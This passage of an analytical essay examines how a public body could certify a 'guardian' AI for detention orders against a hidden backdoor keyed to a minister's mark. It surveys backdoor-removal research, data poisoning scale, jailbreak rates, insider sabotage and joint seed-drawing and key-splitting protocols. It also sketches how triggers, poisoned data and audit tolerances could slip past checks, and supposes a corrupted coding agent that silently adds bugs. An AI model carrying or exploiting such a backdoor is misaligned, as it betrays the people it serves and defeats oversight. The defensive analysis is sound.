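and τ is 1/4. The defender questions the suspect model with a standard procedure, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the products that carry large weights. If the model makes few enough errors, the list comes out the same wherever its builder put them. The defender then sets the model aside and estimates the weights from fresh cases with known answers. The minister's mark sits in other digits of the order and never gets onto the list.

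For this rule, the proof covers a model that is wrong on at most one in 2,304 random inputs. The class also includes shallow decision trees, and for some of its members the method is believed to be much more efficient than learning the rule from scratch. But anyone who can reduce the statute to three checkboxes can program the check directly and doesn't need a trained AI to enforce it.

### What canonicalisation guarantees

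Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly, as any procedure that maliciously picks one model from the many with good average accuracy. Their remedy, canonicalisation, takes that choice away from the builder. The defender specifies a distribution of clean models, such as those honest training would produce, without reference to the suspect model. Given any sufficiently accurate model, canonicalisation must output one that is accurate on average and behaves almost exactly like a random draw from the clean distribution.

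A canonical guardian can still give wrong answers, and might release the order against the journalist by mistake. But it would have been just as likely to do so if it had started from any other contractor's model, so the minister's office would gain nothing by corrupting the contractor.

The guarantee holds only if the suspect model is accurate on average and the true answers have one of the three forms, with cases spread evenly over the possible inputs. The defender can check the first condition on a random sample of cases, but in general has to take the second on trust. The attacker may build the whole model but must not be able to influence the true answers. A home government could influence them, since it may supply the past orders and also decide which of them count as lawful.

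No such method can work for every problem. If the true answers follow no pattern, a model's answer to one case can't be used to infer the answer to the next, and treating the suspect model is no easier than training a new one.

### Asking about similar cases

Randomised smoothing, a better-known defence, also queries the model many times. It makes small random changes to the input each time and combines the answers. This works well against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool an honestly trained model, because the model still answers correctly on most of the neighbouring inputs.

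A dishonest builder can also corrupt the guardian's answers on cases similar to the disputed one. If the guardian releases every order against one journalist, it will release versions of the same order with a different date or wording, and its average accuracy will hardly fall. The methods in *Oblivious Defense* avoid this problem by asking the guardian about random cases from the whole range, most of them far from the disputed one.

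Smoothing, which adds noise to the model's inputs, could still disable the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analysed a version that neutralises a backdoor if the defender knows how much the trigger alters the input. But a builder who knows what noise the defender will add can design a trigger to withstand it, and enough noise to erase a large trigger may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

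### A game with a random trigger

A defender that can recognise a triggered order when it arrives may not need to repair the guardian. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks an honest function f and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then builds f\*, which differs from f on x\* but on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

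The result depends on how rich a class of functions the attacker can choose from. A defender with unlimited computing time almost always wins if ε is much smaller than one divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender trains fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, runs them on the input, and rejects the input if the suspect's answer differs from the majority's. This method is also fast if the class is easy to learn.

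Decision trees are even easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. The defender only has to count the tests an input goes through before the tree gives an answer, because a backdoor that changes very few inputs needs an unusually long path. Polynomial-size circuits can express practically any feasible computation, and they have no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A large language model is probably closer to these circuits than to decision trees.

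For a guardian, the larger difficulty is that Christiano and colleagues require the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide a backdoor. The minister's office does choose its trigger, since a backdoor that fires on a random order is no use to it. *Oblivious Defense* lets the attacker choose the input, but in return it assumes that the attacker controls neither the distribution of cases nor their true answers.

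Christiano and colleagues also suggest giving the defender more information about how the function was made. In the case where they find defense impossible, a defender who had the secret key used in the construction could easily spot the trigger. A certifying body that had watched the guardian's training might have such information.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that the hardest cases require an attacker with more control than poisoned labels provide. If the trigger's rule enters training only through the labels, then training has learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples can learn it too. An employee who can only mislabel data therefore cannot install a signature check that defenders are unable to reconstruct, but a developer who sets the weights or the random numbers directly might be able to. The defender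 still needs examples of triggered inputs, and an office that uses its mark twice a year will leave very few.

### Removal without a proof

Engineers have removed backdoors from language models without any such theorem, often after finding the trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that write by filling in blanks, removal guided by a recovered trigger cut the backdoor's average success rate from 95 to 1 per cent. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger, but a certifying body facing the minister's mark would not know it.

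Other methods don't need that knowledge. The defence in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses the same settings whatever the trigger. In tests on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that misbehaved whenever a prompt began "As my personal assistant", it cut the backdoor's success rate from 83.5 per cent to zero when the effect was toxic output, and from 89.4 to 1.4 per cent when the effect was a refusal to answer. The method in *BackFlush* (2026) is also designed to eliminate backdoors whose trigger and effect are both unknown.

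A certifying body could reasonably apply such a treatment to every guardian as a precaution, but it could not tell whether the treatment had worked. The researchers checked by trying the trigger again, which they could do because they had planted it.

### Splitting up a detention order

To use the adding-machine method on the order against the journalist, the certifying body would have to draw random detention orders whose verdicts together determine the verdict on this one. Nobody knows how to do that for legal judgements. No order lies halfway between this arrest and a lawful arrest for burglary, and correct rulings on a burglary and a tax fraud cannot be combined into a ruling on whether "threat to public order" states an offence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader classes of real-world problems have the structure their methods need.

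An exception triggered by a particular order can corrupt whichever ruling matters, even though a guardian could rule separately on each element of the statute: the offence, the approval and the time limit. Those elements are all parts of the same order, and none is a random case.

### A clerk who restates the case

The closest institutional version would be an independent clerk who rewrites each order in a fixed form before the guardian sees it. Nobody appears to have proposed this for a guardian, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on a rough parallel in software. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) protects models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, by extracting only the core functional requirements from a request. Backdoors in these models succeeded about 89 per cent of the time on average without a defence, and this method cut their success rate to zero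 in 11 of 18 combinations of model, attack and benchmark.

In the same study, simple paraphrasing did worse, leaving an average attack success rate of about 24 per cent on one benchmark, and the researchers warn that rewriting is not guaranteed to remove a trigger's meaning. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier defence, which translates a prompt into German and back, for assuming that triggers do not survive rewording.

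A clerk would remove anything that depends on the exact text, such as the signature at the end of the reference number, a code made of spelling mistakes, or a telling choice between two synonyms. The clerk could also leave out the name of the office that issued the order.

A sufficiently strict form could be tested exhaustively. With six fields and eight options in each, it could be filled in 262,144 ways, and an auditor could submit every one. The test would expose any backdoor if the guardian always gave the same answer to the same form and saw nothing else, not even the date. But the clerk would then have to decide which option fits "threat to public order", and that is the judgement the minister's office wants to influence. The guardian would be little more than a lookup table, and the public would need a reason to trust the clerk.

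A looser form leaves the judgement to the guardian but gives it the facts of the case, and an exception can depend on those facts. The police could arrange a trigger by making the arrest at an agreed hour and alleging two unusual offences together, and an honest clerk would record both. A secret loyalty needs no such signal. Removing the journalist's name would give it less information, but the statute may give journalists extra protection. The guardian could then apply that protection only if the clerk recorded the person's profession, which the exception could also use.

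## What does it settle if the certifying body trains the model itself?

A certifying body that cannot reliably clean a contractor's guardian could train the guardian itself. This design is meant to protect against the developer, which otherwise controls every stage of training. Nobody appears to have proposed it for guardians. The closest published arguments are for publicly built models in general, mostly for the sake of openness or independence from foreign suppliers. The amount of protection depends on how much of the training the body does itself.

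### From scratch, from a recipe or from a finished model

In the fullest version, the certifying body gathers its own data, writes its own code, draws its own seeds and trains from new random weights on machines it controls. The contractor who did the minister's office a favour then cannot slip marked orders into the training examples, add a signature check or rig the random numbers. The office would have to recruit someone inside the body or tamper with something the body gets from outside.

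In a second version, a contractor supplies the training code, datasets and settings, and the certifying body runs the training. The contractor never holds the finished weights, so it cannot swap the file or add a checking routine afterwards. If the body draws the random seeds, and the code uses them as described, the attack that tampers only with random numbers fails too. But the contractor still writes the code and picks the examples. If a few hundred of those examples pair the office's mark with the answer "release", the body's staff may train the exception into the guardian while following every instruction correctly.

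The body at least has the training data and can search it. Lamerton and Roger's monitor gave useful warnings when one training conversation in 32 was poisoned, but an attacker may need to poison a far smaller share. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic backdoored models of 600 million to 13 billion weights with 250 malicious documents. If each document were 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads), the 250 would make up about one part in 60 million of a 15-trillion-token dataset.

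The third version starts from a developer's finished model, which the body trains further on detention orders. The body can't control what the developer did before the handover, and some exceptions survive further training, but it alone decides what the guardian learns about detention law. The body could also pick a model whose weights were public before parliament passed the law. The developer is unlikely to have agreed a mark with the minister's office for a guardian nobody had yet planned. However, the developer could still have given the model a broad loyalty to itself or to a political leader, which requires no knowledge of detention orders.

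The table sets out the developer's remaining access in each version, assuming that the body also runs the guardian in service.

| | From scratch | Developer's recipe | Developer's finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Closed, except for bought-in data | Open, but the body can search it | Open, except for the final stage |
| **Training code** | Closed | Open, but the body can review it | Open, except for the final stage |
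| **Random seeds** | Closed | Closed if the body draws them | Open, except for the final stage |
| **Finished weights** | Closed | Closed | Open until handover |
| **Deployment** | Closed | Closed | Closed |

### When the supplier also brings the know-how

Running a recipe on trusted machines resembles a safeguard that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, in which a hired company proves mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm with honestly drawn random numbers. The client can supply the numbers, the company can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training alone, though Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will mature. They are more concerned that the method works only when the company supplies only computing power. They consider the problem considerably harder if the company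 also supplies expertise in machine learning, and they leave that case for future work.

Whether the body relies on a proof of this kind or on its own machines, it can establish only that the training followed the instructions. If the contractor wrote the instructions, they may contain the exception. Suppose the contractor advises the body to buy a dataset of old court files, and to keep long reference numbers in full because they help the guardian match attachments to orders. There are sound engineering reasons for both suggestions, but the second also ensures that the guardian sees the part of the order where the office hides its mark. To tell good advice from bad, the body needs people who know about as much as the contractor does, and if it had enough of them, it would have little need for the contractor.

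The certifying body can reduce the problem by testing the advice. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a language model that Swiss public institutions trained and documented openly, describes separate trials of each major design change in a model of 1.5 billion weights. The developers then combined the successful changes in a model of 3 billion weights, which matched a standard design's prediction error with 30 to 40 per cent less training text. A certifying body could run the same trials on a contractor's recipe and drop every ingredient that makes no measurable difference, but a careful contractor would then attach the exception to an ingredient that helps.

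### What the body still buys

Apertus is also the nearest real example of the full version. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) to train models of 8 and 70 billion weights from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text. But much of what they used came from companies. They used Nvidia's chips and adapted its training software. Their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, came from the French company Mistral, and most of their text came from web collections that Hugging Face had prepared.

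The chips are probably the least worrying purchase, because a chip would have to detect what it was calculating and then alter the weights to serve a particular purpose. Web text is much easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted malicious text in public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. Users could afterwards bypass the model's safety rules. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered their web text for toxic language, personal data and sites whose owners had opted out, but a poisoned page that looked harmless could pass all these filters.

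Other companies' models influenced the later stages of training more directly. To teach Apertus which answers to prefer, the team collected sample answers from five models made by Meta and Alibaba. For controversial questions, it wrote a charter of Swiss values, one article of which reserves ultimate control to humans. It then had Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, rate how well each answer followed the charter on a scale from 1 to 9, without explaining the ratings. The team tested this judge on answers it had used the same Qwen model to make worse. Such a test can show that the judge recognises poor answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge is impartial.

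A detention guardian trained this way would learn from the judge model whether "threat to public order" states an offence precisely enough. If the judge model slightly favoured one minister on such questions, the guardian could learn that bias even though the body had written the charter and run every computation. For one narrow task, the body could use lawyers instead of the judge model. At 15 minutes per order, 10,000 orders would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. The guardian would still need general skill in reading and reasoning, and developers have so far taught much of that with other models' output.

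The dependence continued in the next release. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the new version to follow instructions partly on answers written by models from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and OpenAI. They also started from version 1.0's weights instead of new random ones, so anything an attacker had planted in the first version could still be present in the second.

The body's programmers will probably also use AI coding assistants, which may come from the developers the design is meant to exclude. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that Chinese intelligence has corrupted by flooding public repositories with poisoned code. The agent adds subtle bugs only when it recognises American software, and nobody discovers this for nine months. A corrupted assistant that recognised a guardian's training code could loosen a data filter or replace the body's random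 numbers. The code that handles data and seeds is probably short enough for people to review line by line, which would make such tampering harder.

### What it would cost

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI governance initiative, estimates that the leading training run of 2025, which produced xAI's Grok 4, cost $480 million in hardware and electricity, excluding staff. It projects that the cost of the leading run will rise by a factor of 2.4 each year, to about $1.15 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The paper cautions that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

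Abecassis and colleagues think no middle-sized country can sustain a frontier programme alone, so they propose that such countries pool computers, researchers and data, citing the CERN physics laboratory and Airbus as precedents. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 AI chips, about six times as many as the Swiss team used at its peak, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They think such capacity could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but keeping up would take significantly more investment. The EU held only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75 per cent for the United States, and the gigafactory plan relies on American chips. Countries could rent foreign computers at first, but Abecassis and colleagues warn that the provider could manipulate a model's behaviour.

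The blueprint argues for national independence and economic strength, but a guardian needs neither a frontier budget nor a share of the market. The main training run for the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating it would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. If renting a chip costs $2 to $3 an hour, the main run would cost $12 million to $18 million, or about 3 per cent of the Grok 4 figure. Experiments, failed runs and salaries would add to that, but many governments could afford it. A public body can therefore train a guardian from scratch, although the result may not be good enough.

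### How far behind can a guardian be?

There seems to be no published estimate of how capable a guardian must be relative to the systems it restrains. If police officers write the detention orders themselves, the guardian mainly has to read accurately. Apertus may not yet do even that well enough. In Liip's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, Josef Kruckenberg, head of generative AI at the Zurich digital agency, says that version 1.5 follows instructions better and more readily refuses to answer when it lacks information. But it lags behind commercial models in faithfulness, meaning that the available sources support every part of an answer. An unfaithful guardian might report that a judge approved an order when the attachments contain no such approval.

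The Swiss team has other goals. In CSCS's release announcement (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents in-house, a task that involves no adversary.

A ministry with a frontier model would try to make "threat to public order" look like a stated offence to the guardian. It could generate a hundred versions of the report on the journalist's arrest and submit the one most likely to succeed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's rules, and left that protection to whoever deploys it. On a standard test of harmful requests, the larger 2025 model failed about 10 per cent of the time when testers asked directly and about 36 per cent when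 they used jailbreaks written by people. A frontier model that tailored its wording to one guardian could presumably succeed more often.

Abecassis and colleagues put freely released models more than six months behind the best closed ones, though only about three months behind in some capabilities. A certifying body that adapted a released model would start that far behind. One that trained from scratch would probably start further back, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail those released as weights alone. Suppose a guardian starts six months behind and serves for two years. On its last day, the ministry's drafting model is two and a half years ahead of it. At the blueprint's growth rate, the leading training run would then cost about nine times as much as the leading run did two and a half years earlier.

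The guardian has an easier job than the ministry, which has to make an unlawful order look lawful. The guardian only has to find one missing requirement, and it can refuse any order it cannot understand. But if it refuses too many, lawful arrests stall and the police will demand an override. For detention orders with clear requirements, a lag of a year or two may be tolerable. The same lag would be much riskier for a guardian meant to restrain other AI systems, such as agents that run a police force's computers, because those systems could exploit its weaknesses faster than people could correct them. The version that best excludes the developer may therefore also produce the weakest guardian.

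### The certifier's own staff

If the body trains the guardian, people inside it choose the data, draw the seeds and hold the weights. An insider at a regulator has abused this kind of access before. Ronald Harris was for years a technician in the electronic division of Nevada's Gaming Control Board, the state agency that checks slot machines, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*.

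Harris secretly wrote a program for the laptops that the Board's field agents used to check whether machines worked correctly. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, the laptop installed the cheat when an agent connected it to a machine. After that, a particular sequence of coins would trigger a jackpot. The Board's own inspections spread this backdoor, apparently without the agents' knowledge.

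The equivalent in a certifying body would be an engineer who maintains the software for testing the guardian. A test program needs to read the weights but not change them, so the body can give it read-only access and have someone other than the program's author compare the hash of the weights file before and after each test.

By late 1994 Harris had found a way to cheat without tampering, by predicting the results of certain keno and poker machines. A certifier's employee could similarly study where an honest guardian makes mistakes and sell the ministry a list of wordings that get unlawful orders released. Checking the weights would not reveal this, because nobody would have changed them.

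The authorities caught Harris because his accomplice, Reid McNeal, won a $100,000 keno prize in Atlantic City. They arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid out, and Harris after he flew back to Las Vegas. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in earlier jackpots but said that nobody knew the real total. A guardian's improper release of a detention order is much less conspicuous than a $100,000 prize.

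In 1998 a judge sentenced Harris to seven years, telling him that "the depth of your betrayal was complete". The prospect of prison should deter some people, though it had not deterred Harris. The state had every reason to prosecute a man who had cheated its casinos, but it might be less willing to prosecute if the tampering had served a minister. That would be a case of a certifier captured by its own government, which is a harder problem.

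One case from the 1990s isn't enough to estimate how often insiders commit crimes, but a training project gives them plenty of opportunities. Apertus 1.5 had a core team of 23 people and dozens of other contributors. Only six of the 23 had been on the 17-person core team for version 1.0. A certifying body would also have to hire experts, many of whom would come from AI companies and might still have friends, shares or obligations there.

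### Can a public body be more open than a company?

The best reply to the insider problem is that a public body can let outsiders watch the training. Companies keep their data and methods secret for commercial reasons, and Xu and colleagues point out that even the strongest freely released models usually come without data, code or recipes. The Swiss project publishes all of these. It also publishes logs and intermediate versions of the weights, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, the organisation that offers Apertus to users abroad.

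The project has also disclosed awkward facts. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported that an Alibaba model judged adherence to the Swiss charter, which outsiders would not otherwise know. They also disclosed that they had deliberately put a small set of poisoned examples into the training data for research, and they published the set. They reported going back to an earlier state of the 70-billion-weight model after an invalid result that they attribute to a hardware failure. A repair like that would give an insider a good excuse to change something in a guardian's training, so outsiders would want to know about every such repair.

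An outside assessment was less favourable. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the project's public summary of its training data a C for transparency, with a score of 54 per cent. The parts on public datasets and data processing scored 100 per cent. The part on web crawlers, which disclosed their use but not how the team had used them, scored about 2 per cent. The grade covers only the summary, and the full release contains much more. Still, an outsider could poison the data through web crawling, so a guardian's auditors would need the details the summary left out.

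Outsiders also need to confirm that the published data produced the published weights. Repeating the whole run is too expensive for most of them, but they could repeat pieces of it. The Swiss team saved the training state every 250 steps, and the larger model took about 1.1 million steps. With two neighbouring saves and the data used between them, an outsider could rerun that stretch in about 1,400 GPU-hours on average, which would cost roughly $3,000 to $4,000 at the rental prices assumed above. The results would differ slightly because of rounding, so the checker would need to know how large a difference rounding alone could cause. A certifying body could release every save and let critics choose which stretches to test.

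Such spot checks could catch an employee who secretly departed from the published record. They would miss one who had put poisoned examples into the published dataset, because the rerun would use the same examples and reproduce the exception. To detect that, someone would have to find the examples among trillions of tokens. Publishing the weights also helps the ministry, which could test thousands of wordings on its own copy of the guardian before submitting an order. The body could publish the data and code but let auditors examine the weights only on its premises, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

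Openness is hardest to maintain when the public body itself is under suspicion. In recorded interviews with investigators, Harris alleged that senior people at the Gaming Control Board had granted licences under political pressure. The attorney general's office, part of the same state government, investigated. In a letter published in the Las Vegas Sun as *Public comment inappropriate*, the office wrote that it had thoroughly examined all of Harris's allegations and found them unsubstantiated. That finding may well be correct, but the tapes were confidential, and television viewers saw them only because someone leaked them to ABC. A law creating a certifying body could require it to publish its training records on a fixed schedule and forbid the government to suspend publication when an investigation begins.

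## How can several parties share control of training so that none can plant an exception alone?

A certifying body can exclude the contractor by training the guardian itself, but one of its engineers could still abuse the job as Ronald Harris did at Nevada's Gaming Control Board. Shared control mainly defends against such an engineer by dividing the training secrets among parties with opposed interests, so that a dishonest employee of one party cannot tamper with the guardian without help from the others. For detention orders, the parties might be the supreme court, the largest opposition party and a university, each with its own staff and computers.

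The methods come from cryptography and software security, and nobody seems to have put them together for a guardian.

### What each secret allows

| Training secret | What a sole holder could do | How several parties can share it |
|---|---|---|
| **Random seeds** | Replace the random numbers with doctored ones that carry a backdoor | Draw the seed jointly |
| **Unpublished data** | Add poisoned examples, or coach the guardian on the auditors' hidden test cases | Require approval from two parties for every change |
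| **Signing keys** | Make the servers accept a corrupted model in place of the approved one | Split the key so that nobody holds all of it |

The servers that run the guardian should accept only a weights file with a valid digital signature, so anyone who holds the whole signing key can make them run a different model, however carefully the parties trained the approved one. Unpublished data often include the rules of the filters that remove suspicious text. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned text that gets past it.

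Publishing the random numbers after training doesn't expose a backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for the networks they analysed, an auditor given the model and the doctored numbers still cannot efficiently detect the tampering.

The parties can at least stop anyone from making up individual random numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the stream. Anyone with the seed can recompute the stream, so an altered number would not match. The seed also fixes the order of the training data. An insider can then choose only the seed, typically a few hundred bits, and the parties can remove that choice by drawing the seed jointly.

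### Flipping coins together

Goldwasser and colleagues' proposed remedies for tampered randomness differ in whom everyone has to trust. If the certifying body supplies the random numbers, one of its employees can rig them. If the trainer proves that it sampled them properly, for instance by deriving them from a public source, everyone has to trust that source. A body that distrusts its own staff can instead have several servers flip coins together, and the result is random as long as at least one of them is honest. The idea goes back to the cryptographer Manuel Blum, who showed in 1981 how two people who distrust each other could toss a coin by telephone.

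Suppose the court, the opposition and the university need eight random bits. Each secretly draws a string:

| Party | String |
|---|---|
| Court | 10110010 |
| Opposition | 01101100 |
| University | 11100001 |
| **Combined** | **00111111** |

They combine the strings by exclusive-or, which puts a 1 in each column where an odd number of strings have a 1. The first column holds 1, 0 and 1, so the result begins with 0.

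If the parties announced their strings in turn, the last one could choose its string to produce any result it wanted. Each party therefore first publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its string, its name and a long random number. In practice, nobody can find a second string that fits the same hash, so no party can change its string later. The random number stops the others from hashing all 256 possible strings to find the match. The name stops the opposition from copying the court's commitment and later its string. Two identical strings cancel out under exclusive-or, so the university alone would then decide the result.

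Once all three commitments are public, the parties reveal their strings and check one another's hashes. One honest party is enough to make the result random. If the court and the opposition conspire to get 00000000 and their strings combine to 11011110, they succeed only if the university also drew 11011110. The chance of that is one in 256, as it is for any other result they might want.

The parties should draw the seed only after they have fixed the data and the code. An insider who knew the seed in advance could choose poisoned examples to suit it.

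### The last party can walk away

The party that reveals last learns the result before anyone else and can refuse to reveal. Suppose it wants a coin to come up 1. If it sees that the result will be 0, it claims a computer failure, and the others toss again without it. This raises its overall chance of getting a 1 from one half to three quarters.

More elaborate protocols reduce this advantage but cannot remove it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that when at least half the parties may be dishonest, any coin-flipping protocol lets someone bias the coin by an amount on the order of 1/r, where r is the number of rounds of messages. Doubling the rounds at best halves the bias.

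For a training seed, this matters little. If the court and the opposition conspire, they can wait for the university's string and then reveal both of theirs, either one, or neither, which lets them choose among four random results. But a backdoor needs a specially built string, and four random ones are hardly better than one. Even if the backdoor needed only 40 bits to take particular values, a random string would have them about once in 1.1 trillion draws, and a choice of four would raise the odds to about four in 1.1 trillion. The conspirators also couldn't tell which of the four seeds would produce a guardian they liked, because they would have to train a model on each before the deadline for revealing.

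### A generator that one man could rig

Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for lotteries in many US states. He also wrote software for the random number generators that several of those lotteries used. He added code that let him predict the numbers on only three dates a year, and then only for evening draws on certain weekdays. The generator worked properly the rest of the time, so ordinary statistical tests had almost no chance of exposing the planted exception.

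Between 2005 and 2011, Tipton and his friends and relatives won prizes in Colorado, Wisconsin, Kansas and Oklahoma. They also won a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa, the largest of the prizes, but never collected it because the state lottery required them to identify who had bought the ticket. Colleagues later recognised Tipton in a shop's security video, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

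An outside firm had audited the generator, but investigators said Tipton installed the code afterwards. Comparing hashes before each draw can reveal such a late change, as long as someone else does the comparison. A joint draw would have protected the lotteries even if nobody had compared hashes, because Tipton's machine would have supplied only one of the strings. A rigged generator endangers more systems when it becomes a published standard, as many cryptographers suspect happened with Dual_EC_DRBG.

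### Splitting a key

The parties can draw a seed once and publish it, but they need the signing key every time they approve a new version of the guardian. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide such a secret so that any two of three people can use it but none can alone. The method works because two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 42, and a line starts at height 42 and rises by a random amount, say 15, with each step to the right. Its heights after one, two and three steps are 57, 72 and 87. The court receives 57, the opposition 72 and the university 87. The court and the university can work out that the line rises by 30 over two steps, so it started at 57 − 15 = 42. On its own, the court knows only one point, and lines through that point can start at any height. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number so that a single share reveals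 nothing about the secret. If three parties must cooperate, a parabola replaces the line.

The parties can use a threshold signature, in which each party computes part of the signature from its own share of the key. If they instead assembled the key on one computer to sign, whoever ran that computer could copy the key. They can also generate the shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists.

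Secret sharing also reduces a party's power to affect a coin flip by quitting partway through. After committing to its string, each party gives the others shares of it, and any two of the three parties can then rebuild a string that its owner withholds. This works only if most of the parties are honest, and Cleve's theorem does not rule out a fair coin flip in that case.

### How many honest parties are enough?

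Under a two-of-three rule, two conspirators can sign a corrupted guardian. Requiring all three signatures would stop them, but one party could then block an urgent repair by losing its share or refusing to sign.

The creators of Zcash, a digital currency that can hide who pays whom, chose the strict rule for a secret they needed only once. To set up the system, they had to compute public numbers from secret ones, and anyone who kept all the secret numbers could have counterfeited coins. In October 2016, six people in different places each contributed a piece of the secret and then destroyed their piece, in what cryptographers call a key ceremony. A counterfeiter would have needed all six pieces, so users only had to believe that at least one of the six had been honest.

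ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, cannot destroy its most important cryptographic key, because it uses the key several times a year to authenticate the top level of the internet's naming system. At each of its two sites, at least three of seven outside volunteers must help unlock the device that holds the key. When the pandemic prevented travel in April 2020, several volunteers sent their own keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video. This kept the naming system running, but it gave the staff keys that outsiders were supposed to hold as a check on them. A certifying body would be tempted to do the same if the guardian failed while one of the body's parties was unavailable.

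A guardian's random seed resembles the Zcash secret, so all the parties can help generate it, and one honest party is enough to keep it secure. For signing, a two-of-three rule is probably more practical, but only if the two parties most likely to work together are not both on the government's side.

### Two approvals for every change

Someone has to read and edit the training data, so the parties cannot divide it as they divide a key. They can instead require that someone from a second party approve each change before the storage system accepts it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the release of a new model. They also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and a log of every step that filters or alters the data.

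The same rule should cover the training code, where one edited line could replace the jointly drawn seed. It should also cover the written rules used to teach the guardian how to judge. Suppose those rules require an order to name "a stated offence", and an AI model uses them to rate thousands of practice answers. An engineer who added "or equivalent grounds" could shift the ratings towards releasing the order against the journalist without changing any training examples.

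The second person has to come from a different party, since two engineers on one team may share a manager who wants the change. The approver also needs time to understand the change. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these controls slow work down, and people who must approve dozens of changes a day may stop reading them. One remedy is canary testing, in which staff add known-bad examples to see whether the filters catch them. The court could do the same with human approvers, by occasionally submitting a bad change to see who signs it.

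Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that separate teams build different stages of a filter, so that no single insider knows how to get past all of it. They warn that this can produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system.

### Checking by running it again

Someone still has to run the training, and that person could use a seed or data that the parties didn't approve. The most direct check is to rerun the calculation, as outsiders could do with stretches of the Apertus run, but rounding complicates the comparison because the order of additions affects the answer. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that differs between models of chip. Even a single type of chip can give different results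 when it schedules the same work differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) is about reproducing this kind of GPU-level non-determinism.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that if an auditor ignores small differences, a cheat can accumulate many shifts that each fall within the tolerance. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the order of every addition on every type of chip. At the company Gensyn, they trained a model of 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens this way. They published the data, the code, a hash for each step and the weights after every hundredth step, so anyone can rerun any of the roughly 81,000 steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result.

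Training took about five times as long as it would have with standard optimised software. If the same factor applied to the larger Apertus model, its main run would cost $60 million to $90 million. The check also relies on Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations, so the parties would want a second version written by someone else.

A complete check needs many volunteers. If one of the 81,000 steps were doctored, outsiders who reran 1,000 at random would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of picking it. Most steps processed about 4.7 million tokens, so one could easily hold 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each, though a model might not learn a backdoor from a single step.

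### Cheaper checks on a sample

Fine-tuning can be checked by rerunning a random sample of its steps. As with the coin flip, the trainer must commit before learning the outcome, so it seals a record of every step before the sample is drawn. Xia and colleagues tested this method on a 7-billion-weight model, planting two false reports and one skipped update among 100 steps. A random check of ten steps exposed one of the false reports and then stopped. Keeping repeatable records slowed the training of models of this size by 13 to 50 per cent, and the auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer.

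A party's ability to abandon the draw would be a serious threat here. If ten of 200 steps are bad and the auditor reruns ten at random, the chance of selecting at least one bad step is 41 per cent. A cheat who could choose among four draws would reduce that chance to less than 3 per cent. Xia and colleagues therefore design the system around drand, a public service in which several organisations jointly issue random numbers at fixed times, although their prototype used random numbers drawn locally.

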